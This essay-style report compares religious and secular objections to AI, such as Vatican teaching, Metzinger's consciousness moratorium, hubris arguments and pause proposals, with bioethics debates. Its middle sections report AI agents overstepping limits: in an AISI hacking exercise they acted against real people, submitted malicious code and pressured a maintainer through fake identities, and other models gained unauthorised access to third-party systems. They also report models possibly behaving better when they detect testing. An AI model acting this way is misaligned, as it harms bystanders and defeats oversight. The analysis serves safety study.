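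In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick quotes Pope Leo XIV as writing in his encyclical that AI is not necessarily "antagonistic to humanity" or "inherently evil", although it cannot be morally neutral. The Pope calls for "adequate regulatory tools" and, according to Kaebnick, open intellectual property, to keep a tiny and very rich group from holding the power of AI.

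American evangelicals had drawn a similar boundary in 2019, when the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, published a statement of principles on AI. Its signatories treated the development of AI as a sign of human creativity, but said that no one should assign human identity, worth or moral agency to a technology. In 2023 the Convention itself passed a resolution calling for human dignity to be central to any regulation of AI.

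Part of this objection does not depend on religious belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a prominent atheist, argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that governments should outlaw "counterfeit people", meaning AI that passes for human. He compared them to counterfeit money, which damages the trust that everyone relies on. The Vatican likewise calls misrepresenting AI as a person for fraudulent purposes a grave violation that could erode social trust.

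The claim about replacement is harder to assess. If nobody can lose dignity by losing a skill, as the Vatican holds, then a machine cannot reduce a person's dignity by outperforming them. It may, however, change how people treat each other. The note suggests that children who grow up with chatbots may come to see teachers as dispensers of information. This is a prediction about behaviour, like the cloning critics' predictions about parents, and studies of children could support or weaken it.

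### AI as an idol

The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* calls it idolatry to put something people have made in the place of God, and it applies the word to AI. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI gives at least the illusion of speaking. Since AI is a product of human minds, data and labour, the note concludes that people who worship it really worship humanity and become enslaved to their own work.

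Kaebnick describes how a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers who look forward to human-level AI, responded to the encyclical. The founder told a *New York Times* reporter that AI "displaces God" and, if not literally God, is something like the Second Coming.

Kaebnick's reply starts with the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Believers often reject the choice, answering that God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick argues that this answer fails when AI takes God's place, because an AI's choosing something would not make it good, and it is easy to imagine an AI choosing human subjugation. Kaebnick concludes that people should pursue the good and regulate AI accordingly, whether the Pope or the founder is right about AI.

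An enthusiast could answer that a vastly superior AI would know better than people what is good, even if its choices did not make things good. But before deferring to it, people would need reason to think that it knew better and would act on that knowledge, and they could judge this only by standards they already held. Kaebnick also separates two claims that enthusiasts tend to treat as one, that nobody can stop AI and that everybody should celebrate it. If the first were true, he writes, the sensible response might be to run for the hills.

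### Metzinger's moratorium

The secular argument closest to the sacredness reading concerns the machine itself. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, asked for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, had been making the case in lectures and essays for more than a decade. It runs as follows:

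1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer, and there might one day be far more of them than there are people. Such an "explosion" of suffering could be irrevocable.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as to animals, so nobody can calculate the risk.
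4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

Metzinger wanted scientists to use the ban to reduce their ignorance. Depending on what they learned, governments could lift it before 2050, refine it or extend it. He described evolution as the first explosion of suffering, because it drives animals on by frustrating their preferences. Critics of biology had often spoken of nature's wisdom, but Metzinger saw nature as an example of what to avoid.

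Metzinger proposed four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer, though he did not claim that together they guarantee suffering. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that the suffering feels like its own. It must be able to have states that it wants to end. It must also experience those states as simply real, without being able to see them as representations produced by its own processing. He calls this last condition transparency, because it resembles looking through a window without noticing the glass. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that engineers who could reliably prevent any one of these conditions would remove the risk of suffering.

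In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020), Agarwal and Edelman explored how a conscious AI might avoid suffering. In principle, a system could keep its self-model and its sensitivity to bad states but lose transparency, meaning it would recognize its distress as only a representation and still avoid damage. They noted that this would need extra computation. Metzinger saw commercial pressure against such designs, since a machine that cannot switch off its own distress may learn faster.

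Metzinger's argument is a form of the unforeseeable-consequences reading in which the possible victim is the being that people create. It resembles an intrinsic objection because he calls the deliberate creation of artificial selves a red line, leaves almost no room for benefits to people, and condemns the attempt however kind the builders are. But his proposed ban has an end date and conditions for repeal, and he would have no objection left if machines turned out to be incapable of suffering. A critic who thinks that minds are God's to make would still object to a machine that was perfectly happy. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) accordingly places Metzinger's argument under the precautionary principle.

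John Robertson defended cloning on the ground that the child would not otherwise have existed, and the same defence could be made for creating conscious machines. Metzinger's first premise avoids this defence because it concerns the total amount of suffering, not whether any particular being is worse off. The premise is open to objection, however, because Metzinger holds that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and many people who have children, knowing that every child will suffer at times, evidently disagree.

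### Replies to Metzinger

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that the call for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error. People who think only living things can suffer will agree. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that consciousness depends on life. But the case for the moratorium requires only that nobody can rule out suffering in machines. Calling this a category error means putting the chance at zero, and few people are entitled to that much confidence. The rival view, computational functionalism, holds that a system is conscious if it carries out the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was at least a 25 percent chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade.

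Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, accept that the danger is real but reject the moratorium. They think research could identify what consciousness requires, so that companies could build useful systems that lack it, and could produce tests for consciousness to run during training. They concede that the same knowledge would help careless people build conscious machines. Metzinger had also warned that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

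Their more damaging point is that companies could create conscious AI by accident while pursuing better performance. The designers of one AI architecture, Perceiver, unintentionally included some elements of a "global workspace", the system for broadcasting information through the brain that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. A ban on consciousness research would not have applied to their work.

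This makes the ban's scope hard to set. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports a ban on attempts to build conscious AI, partly because a selective ban is more feasible than a global ban on AI research, and because few developers would race to build something with such unclear benefits. Those reasons hold for projects that set out to build a conscious machine, but Metzinger's wording also covers research that knowingly risks creating one. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's estimate and trains a large language model is arguably taking that risk knowingly, in which case the ban covers most of frontier AI and is no longer selective. A ban limited to deliberate attempts would not cover developers who create a conscious system by accident.

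Butlin and Lappas propose five principles that organisations would adopt voluntarily. An organisation would develop conscious systems only if doing so contributed significantly to preventing mistreatment or understanding the risks, and it would advance gradually and consult outside experts. If it believed it had built a conscious system by accident, it would generally pause and not release it. Companies would also avoid overconfident statements about AI consciousness in either direction, and would not train a chatbot to insist that it could not be conscious. In early 2025, Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think that any existing system was conscious.

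They also ask whether, if an AI had moral status, deleting it would be like killing an animal, and how to count the victims if a thousand copies were running. Training might be like brainwashing, or like bringing up a child. Steve Petersen thinks people may create AI that is content to serve, while Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. The 1982 commission described a similar case, that of part-human servants, and left it for others to resolve.

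### Which objections can support a law

The US cloning commission concluded in 1997 that a country that separates church and state cannot base a law on theology alone. One way to apply this to AI is to ask whether a rule's supporters can name someone who would be wronged if it were broken, and explain why in terms that people outside their faith could accept.

A ban on passing AI off as human meets this test, because the person deceived is the victim. Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way. The demand for human control over lethal weapons also meets the test, and people of many religions and none support it. The Vatican's rule on medicine meets it only in part. Patients of any belief can want a doctor who answers for mistakes, but if an AI made better treatment decisions, a patient might reasonably prefer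 it, so the "never" in the Vatican's rule depends on the Church's view of responsibility.

The claim that only God may make a mind fails the test. Religious traditions disagree about it, and making a mind has no victim unless the new mind is one, as Metzinger argues it could be. The charge of idolatry can still guide preachers and parents, but it also fails the test, because worshipping a machine wrongs nobody else in a way the law could recognise. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google self-driving car engineer, founded a church devoted to a godhead built from AI, and a state that protects religious freedom has to tolerate it.

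Metzinger's objection does identify a victim, an AI that can suffer, though nobody knows whether one will ever exist. Governments sometimes legislate under that kind of doubt. In 2022 Britain recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law after a scientific review of the evidence. The evidence for AI is harder to interpret because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain and could describe agony without feeling any, whereas a crab that tends a wound did not learn to do so from such writing. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund research and require companies to assess their systems, but at present it is a weak basis for a ban broad enough to stop frontier AI.

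### What a secular version leaves out

Many believers will think this test removes the most important part of what they have to say. Allen Verhey and Paul Lauritzen made that complaint about two US bioethics commissions, and it applies to the Vatican's documents too. Commonweal observed that the world's media had focused on the call for oversight and regulation in *Antiqua et Nova*, while much of the text is about what a human being is.

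The loss is clear in the case of companionship. A rule that chatbots must disclose what they are protects someone who would mistake one for a person, but it doesn't help a lonely man who knows he is talking to a chatbot and prefers it to his neighbours. The Vatican is at least as worried about him as about the person who is deceived, because it thinks that people become who they are meant to be through relationships with others and with God. A liberal state can fund clubs and visiting schemes, but it should not tell him whom to love.

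The Vatican's note also presents its position in secular terms, offering human rights as "an important point of convergence" for people who do not share the Church's faith. For most purposes that is enough, since people can support the same rule for different reasons. The reasons matter again when people disagree about who has moral standing. Metzinger starts from the principle that all sentient beings have it and that nothing else does. That principle would include a conscious machine but not an early human embryo, whereas the Vatican holds that the embryo has full dignity and that no machine could ever have it. The two sides can agree today on labelling chatbots, but they would have no shared answer if a parliament had to decide whether an AI may be deleted.

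## Unforeseeable consequences and hubris as objections to AI, 2020 to 2026

A critic can object to frontier AI on grounds of hubris and unforeseeable consequences without believing that minds are sacred or that machines can suffer. Mizrahi thinks that humans play God when they pretend to have God's power, knowledge and goodness. His test is whether people could lose control of a technology, fail to foresee its consequences or misuse it, and in 2020 he used AI to show that the test works outside biology. He drew on the ethicist Paula Boddington, who had written in 2017 that people generally have less control over AI the more powerful it is, and that the field moves too fast for anyone to predict even the near future. These were mostly forecasts at the time, but by late 2026 there was evidence on all three of his questions.

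### Losing control

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of 122 runs with seven models, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

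Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle look impossible to solve legitimately, but the agent behaved the same way in runs it could have solved as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in commercial products.

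One possible excuse is that the model took the whole exercise for a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated in its written reasoning, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

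The excuse has more force in four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real third parties. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. So people have already lost control of frontier models for short periods, and in at least one case they did not know it for months.

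### Failing to foresee the consequences

To predict a model's effects on the world, we first need to know what it can do, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that this is getting harder. METR's time horizons stop being a useful measure once models can do nearly all the tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report used longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates and that only a few of the tasks call for judgment.

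In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures and found the rate of progress robust, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 20 hours could mean 9 hours or 46.

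Tests can also overstate what AI models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside the two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A regulator therefore can't assume that test errors always understate the danger.

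Forecasters have also had trouble predicting AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, a METR researcher guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and the researcher wrote, "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the extent to which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "very unexpected". The member who expected the fastest progress had previously given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

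Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not be enough to predict the consequences. AISI knew a great deal about what its models could do, yet it wrote that the agents' behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It was surprised by which abilities the agents used and against whom.

### Misuse

Around the turn of 2026, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would turn photographs of real women into sexualised images on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and X had restricted the feature by mid-January.

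Grok did what its users asked, so this was not a loss of control. It was also easy to foresee, since women had been the targets of fake sexual images for years. For cases like this, Mizrahi recommends laws against abuse over more safety engineering. Here both would have helped, since a stricter filter would have blocked many of the requests.

Under Mizrahi's scheme, a "playing God" argument is strong if the answer to each of three questions is yes, but an argument against nitrogen fertiliser also meets that test. The severity of each possible failure and whether anyone could undo it matter more. Critics of biology also worried about severity and reversibility, and software and living things differ a great deal in both.

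### Copying and recall

The Prince of Wales complained in 1998 that nobody could recall genetic material once it was released. A microbe spreads by itself, while an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone runs it on powerful chips. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw or change a model for every user at once, as X did with Grok's image feature, whereas a seed company cannot do that with a gene that has crossed into a neighbour's field.

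The advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, or when someone steals them. Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing. An escaped laboratory microbe often dies out because it competes badly with its wild relatives, but a copied file does not weaken with time. Anyone who has the file can also fine-tune it, or retrain it on a small set of examples, which can remove the safeguards.

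AISI has tested leaving dangerous material out of the training data as a possible protection. In October 2026 it reported that this works for openly released protein models and leaves their harmless abilities largely intact, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. The suicide genes that synthetic biologists proposed in 2010 have a similar weakness, since a microbe can lose them by mutation. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, controlling access to the original tools protects much less.

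### Testing before release

Testing a model is in some ways far easier than testing an organism. The President's Council on Bioethics objected in 2002 that the last experiments on human cloning would have to be done on children. A developer, by contrast, can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail and rerun it, and record every step. The developer doesn't need an ethics board's approval for this, unless Metzinger is right about the risk of artificial suffering.

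But an AI model, unlike a bacterium in a flask, might behave better because someone is watching. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed AISI's exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the exercise as a test more often. If the second explanation is right, a good result in the laboratory is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside it.

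Testing can also cause accidents. AISI had given the agents internet access, which left a gap in what biologists at Asilomar called physical containment. It was relying on the models' training to prevent harm, much as a biologist might rely on a weakened strain. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because models trained to behave well had not seemed to need that instruction. Its report now advises that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

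AISI also admits that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The most important difference from gene splicing is that a clean safety record loses its value as evidence much faster in AI. The committee that oversaw gene splicing relaxed its rules as years passed without an injury, and each of those years was evidence about roughly the same bacteria. In AI, a clean record comes from models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones.

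### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

In the biological disputes, the people with most at stake often did not exist yet. An edited child cannot agree to the edit, and neither can its grandchildren. The problem of consent is easier for frontier AI in this respect, because most of the people it might harm in the next few years are alive now and can vote, sue and complain.

AI puts far more people at risk than cloning does, though. A cloning attempt endangers a surrogate mother, who can consent, and the child she carries. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not consented, and neither had the women in Grok's pictures. If the worst predictions about superintelligence are right, everyone is at risk, whether or not they use AI. The profits go mostly to the companies and their investors, though the benefits of medicines or cheaper software would spread more widely.

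Nobody could collect the informed consent of eight billion people, and a rule requiring it would also let any one of them veto a power station. The 1982 commission on gene splicing thought society needed a way to give something like a patient's consent. The closest equivalent governments have found is public authorisation, which Britain's Parliament gave for mitochondrial donation. But a vote in one country does not commit the others, and an AI system that can attack computers can attack them from anywhere.

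### Judging a model by what it can do

Douglas, Powell and Savulescu argued that an organism's danger depends on its properties, not on whether it came from a laboratory. Applied to AI, the argument favours rules based on a model's capabilities, such as whether it can break into protected networks or help someone make a pathogen. Who built the model and how much computing power went into it should not matter. The rules would therefore cover a small model with such capabilities but not a very large one that only forecast the weather.

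AISI's incident makes it harder to describe a model's properties apart from its setup. Mythos 5 with internet access and no filters was in practice a different system from Anthropic's public products, even where the underlying models were closely related. Testers should examine the more dangerous version, since a thief or a careless insider would not use the filters. But a regulator who judged every product by that version would be ignoring the safeguards on well-protected services.

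The rules also need tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Whether a law set at that bar applied to a model would depend on a few people's opinions of a few pieces of work.

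Tests of what a model tends to do have the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. Good conduct is weaker evidence, because of the issue on which Anthropic and AISI disagree.

When tests cannot separate safe models from dangerous ones, a model's origin is useful evidence. Biologists judge a new microbe partly by its known relatives. Similarly, the computing power used to train a model, the data it learned from and its resemblance to older models with a long record are all some evidence of what it might do. A rule that requires developers to examine every model above a certain size uses origin as a reason to look closely. This is consistent with the argument about properties, provided that a model that passes a reliable examination faces no further restrictions.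 No examination is currently reliable enough to justify that for the most capable models.

### Why the argument from giftedness does not carry over

Michael Sandel's version of the hubris objection fits AI badly. He objected to parents who master their children's traits instead of accepting them as given. An AI model has no given nature of this kind. All its traits come from its designers, its training or the human writing it learned from, and no one thinks its developers should gratefully accept a talent for deceit. Sandel worried that parents would have too much control over their children, but people have more reason to fear that the maker of a powerful machine will have too little control over it.

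Sandel's concern about humility might still apply to people who use AI to enhance their own achievements, but it is not a reason against building the models, which other people may use to find a cancer drug or translate a letter.

A cruder version of the objection looks for hubris in the makers' personalities. The columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the people creating and funding AI want, "possibly unconsciously, to be God". The philosopher Ben Bayer replies in New Ideal's *If Creating AI Is ‘Playing God,’ Make the Most of It* that she gave no real evidence about anyone's unconscious desires. Mizrahi would set her charge aside for another reason. He distinguishes playing God, which is something people do, from a "God complex", a form of narcissism. Whether a person is modest or narcissistic therefore doesn't settle whether they are taking on a power that nobody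 should have.

### Overconfident institutions

A better version of the hubris reading is about institutions. One form of it accuses AI companies of overconfidence, but the charge is harder to prove because their leaders have publicly acknowledged that AI could go badly wrong. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

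AI companies usually defend continuing their work by saying that others would build the technology anyway and take less care. This defence rests on the flattering assumptions that they are more careful than their rivals, that competition will not change this, and that their own presence doesn't speed up the race. Several companies can each believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. Any overconfidence lies in each company's view of its own character and judgment.

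Outsiders can partly check AI organisations for hubris. The philosopher Allen Buchanan asked critics of synthetic biology for a principled way to tell hubris from foresight, and a partial test is whether an institution looks for its own mistakes, can reverse them and lets someone stop it. AISI does fairly well, since it stopped its exercise within an hour of discovering the incident and published its own errors. Anthropic let METR judge how much AI was accelerating its research but redacted most of the key evidence, though METR could state when a redaction mattered. The public can confirm that an independent reviewer saw the evidence, but has to trust the reviewer's account of it. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

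### Deciding for others

The other institutional charge is that the companies make decisions for people who never gave them the authority. Frankly admitting the risk makes matters worse, because the companies then resemble a surgeon who warns a patient of a one in four chance of disaster and operates without waiting for an answer. The surgeon would have behaved properly if the patient had consented.

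The companies can reply that training a model breaks no law, and that legislators who disapprove could stop them. This reply has force, since most technologies impose some risk on bystanders and societies decide through ordinary politics which risks to allow. It is weaker when legislators cannot see the evidence, or when the people at risk live under a different government. The scientists at the 2015 summit on gene editing made a similar point when they wrote that all nations share the human genome.

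In *「超知能」近づく？*, a 2026 opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of a "runaway model" lets a company shift its responsibility onto its product. They attribute that summer's hacking incidents to poor security. Poor security only partly explains what happened in AISI's exercise, because other models went through the same gap in security and mostly stayed within the task. But people are still responsible for a model that behaves badly, because they trained it, tested it and connected it to the internet.

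The charge that companies are acting without public authorisation carries over from biology to AI better than any other form of the hubris objection, because it needs no premise about nature or anyone's motives. A company could answer it by winning public authorisation under rules that outsiders could enforce, though this would not satisfy someone who thinks that only God may make a mind.

### The dispute over ceding decisions

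In November 2026 AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would do so, and in many cases should. A company product slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Mills, Amodei and others reasoned that if an AI had proved itself better than people at curing disease or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong to keep control from it.

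Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The governor of Maryland, Wes Moore, cited Genesis in saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Unlike critics of biology, who thought that humans were seizing a power that belonged to God, Moore thought they were about to give away one that God had entrusted to them.

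Amodei replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governing society, which he thought should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He argued that efficiency could not justify letting AI govern society, any more than it justifies autocracy. He also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors. Axios stood by its report.

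Amodei's distinction is sound, but some of his earlier remarks fall between the two categories. He told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. That is much closer to governing than to driving, even if the AI derived its criteria from human values, as he added.

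Driving has an agreed measure of success, the number of people hurt per mile. If an AI driver does better over enough miles, the case for letting it drive is strong. People disagree about what a fair distribution of income would be, so no record of results could show that an AI distributes income better than a parliament. The 1982 commission called this ethical uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. METR researcher Matt Putz also told *MIT Technology Review* that "judgment-laden tasks are much harder to study", and governing consists largely of such tasks. The argument from proven superiority therefore supports handing over work whose goal people agree on, as long as they can change the goal and take the work back.

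The companies may disagree less than their quarrel suggests. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, since they all sell products that automate more and more work. OpenAI's Dean Ball said that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expects it welcomes it.

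The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run them will have become too complicated. People would then lose authority without anyone having decided to give it up. A chief executive's promise to preserve human control is little protection against this, and the public cannot hold the company to it. Executives should not be the ones to decide whether humans keep making society's decisions.

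### Replies to the hubris charge

Bayer's essay rejects the accusation of playing God altogether. He is a senior fellow at the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes Rand's philosophy of reason and individualism, and he argues that humans live by gaining control over nature. In the nineteenth century, religious critics opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they read Genesis as ordaining that women should suffer. If relieving that suffering was playing God, he writes, people should do it more often. He accepts that disasters happen when people interfere with things they don't understand. His example is Walter Freeman, who promoted lobotomies despite poor results and the objections of better-qualified colleagues, causing hundreds of unnecessary deaths. Bayer blames those deaths on "criminally foolhardy ignorance" rather than any wish to play God.

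This is a good answer to Noonan, and to anyone who thinks curiosity or technical power is a vice. It does not answer the charge against institutions, and Freeman's case shows why. He was ignorant about brain surgery, but so are most people, and they do no harm because they don't operate. Freeman ignored the people who could have corrected him and made decisions about other people's brains. Critics of AI companies fear the same two faults, and New Ideal has only renamed one of them.

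### Lives lost by waiting

Another reply is that refusing AI also leads to deaths. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that more autonomy for AI in driving, drug design and software "will save a lot of lives". The 1982 commission made the same point about gene splicing, and the commission is right that inaction also needs to be justified.

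Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much the delay would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about eight billion. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. AI will not prevent every death, so the reduction needed is smaller. If AI prevented a tenth of them, about 0.075 points would be enough.

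The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a delay would improve safety. Someone who thinks that rival companies or countries would carry on regardless, or that researchers can learn to control powerful models only by building them, may think it wouldn't help. Someone who takes Amodei's 25 percent seriously, and believes that more time would help, should accept a long delay. Many of the benefits also don't require the most powerful general models. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be able to hack computers or write philosophy. Even if the benefits of going ahead outweighed the risks, a company would not necessarily be entitled to make that judgement for everyone.

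### Whether institutions will slow AI down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that METR found models falling short on open-ended tasks. Naam's comparison also supports the argument. If it is right, societies will have more time to notice and correct mistakes than forecasts of an imminent superintelligence allow, and the unforeseeable-consequences reading becomes much less urgent.

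The argument is most convincing for effects that depend on institutions adopting AI. A hospital cannot replace its doctors overnight, because it has contracts, regulators, insurers and patients to consider. The argument is less convincing for harm that needs nobody's permission. Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions took place within four days, and no organisation had to adopt anything first. Research inside an AI company also faces much less delay, because the company can use a new model the day it builds it.

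People can still stop harm of this kind, as they did in AISI's incident. The technical safeguards had not stopped the code, but a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside a sealed environment, and the maintainer refused to add it to the project. AISI commented that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and that a more capable agent might not meet the same resistance.

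## Restraints on frontier AI compared with those in biology, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, people tried to restrain frontier AI by pausing its development, matching safeguards to the estimated danger, prohibiting superintelligence until certain conditions hold, requiring companies to disclose risks, and reaching international agreements. Each approach had a counterpart in biology. Some proponents deliberately copied biology, while others arrived at similar restraints for their own reasons.

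| Restraint | On frontier AI | In biology | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Open letter, March 2023 | Moratorium on gene splicing, 1974 | Copied |
| Pause | Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Moratorium on gene splicing, 1974 | Similar |
| Graded containment | Company safety levels, from 2023 | Biosafety levels | Copied, later loosened |
| Prohibition until conditions hold | Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Summit on germline editing, December 2015 | Similar |
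| Disclosure and audit | Laws in three US states, 2025 and 2026 | Prudent vigilance, 2010 | Similar |
| International agreement | US–China talks, autumn 2026 | UN declaration on cloning, 2005 | Similar |

### The open letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed.

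The Future of Life Institute wrote in its open letter that society had paused potentially catastrophic technologies before. A footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a microbe more dangerous in order to study it. Nine days later, the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent. The Institute had held its own AI conference at Asilomar in 2017. By the Institute's own account, the letter therefore drew on bioethics.

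But only two of these precedents, the pauses in gene splicing and gain-of-function research, resemble the short halt with a planned restart that the letter proposed. The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new system of review. Governments banned human cloning before anyone could do it, and people gave up eugenics after it had done enormous harm, including the sterilisation of more than 60,000 Americans.

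Most of the letter rests on the unforeseeable-consequences reading, since the Institute complained that not even the creators of these systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. The Institute also objected on grounds of authority, asking whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them and saying that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Six months might have been enough for laboratories and experts to draft safety rules, as the letter proposed, but it was far too short for the public to decide whether it wanted such minds at all.

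No major laboratory announced a pause. The Institute had written that the companies might like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### Anthropic's delay of 2026

By 2026 one of those companies was prepared to slow down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since he expected great benefits from powerful AI and did not want authoritarian states to build it first. But he thought companies now had to go slowly enough to steer its development.

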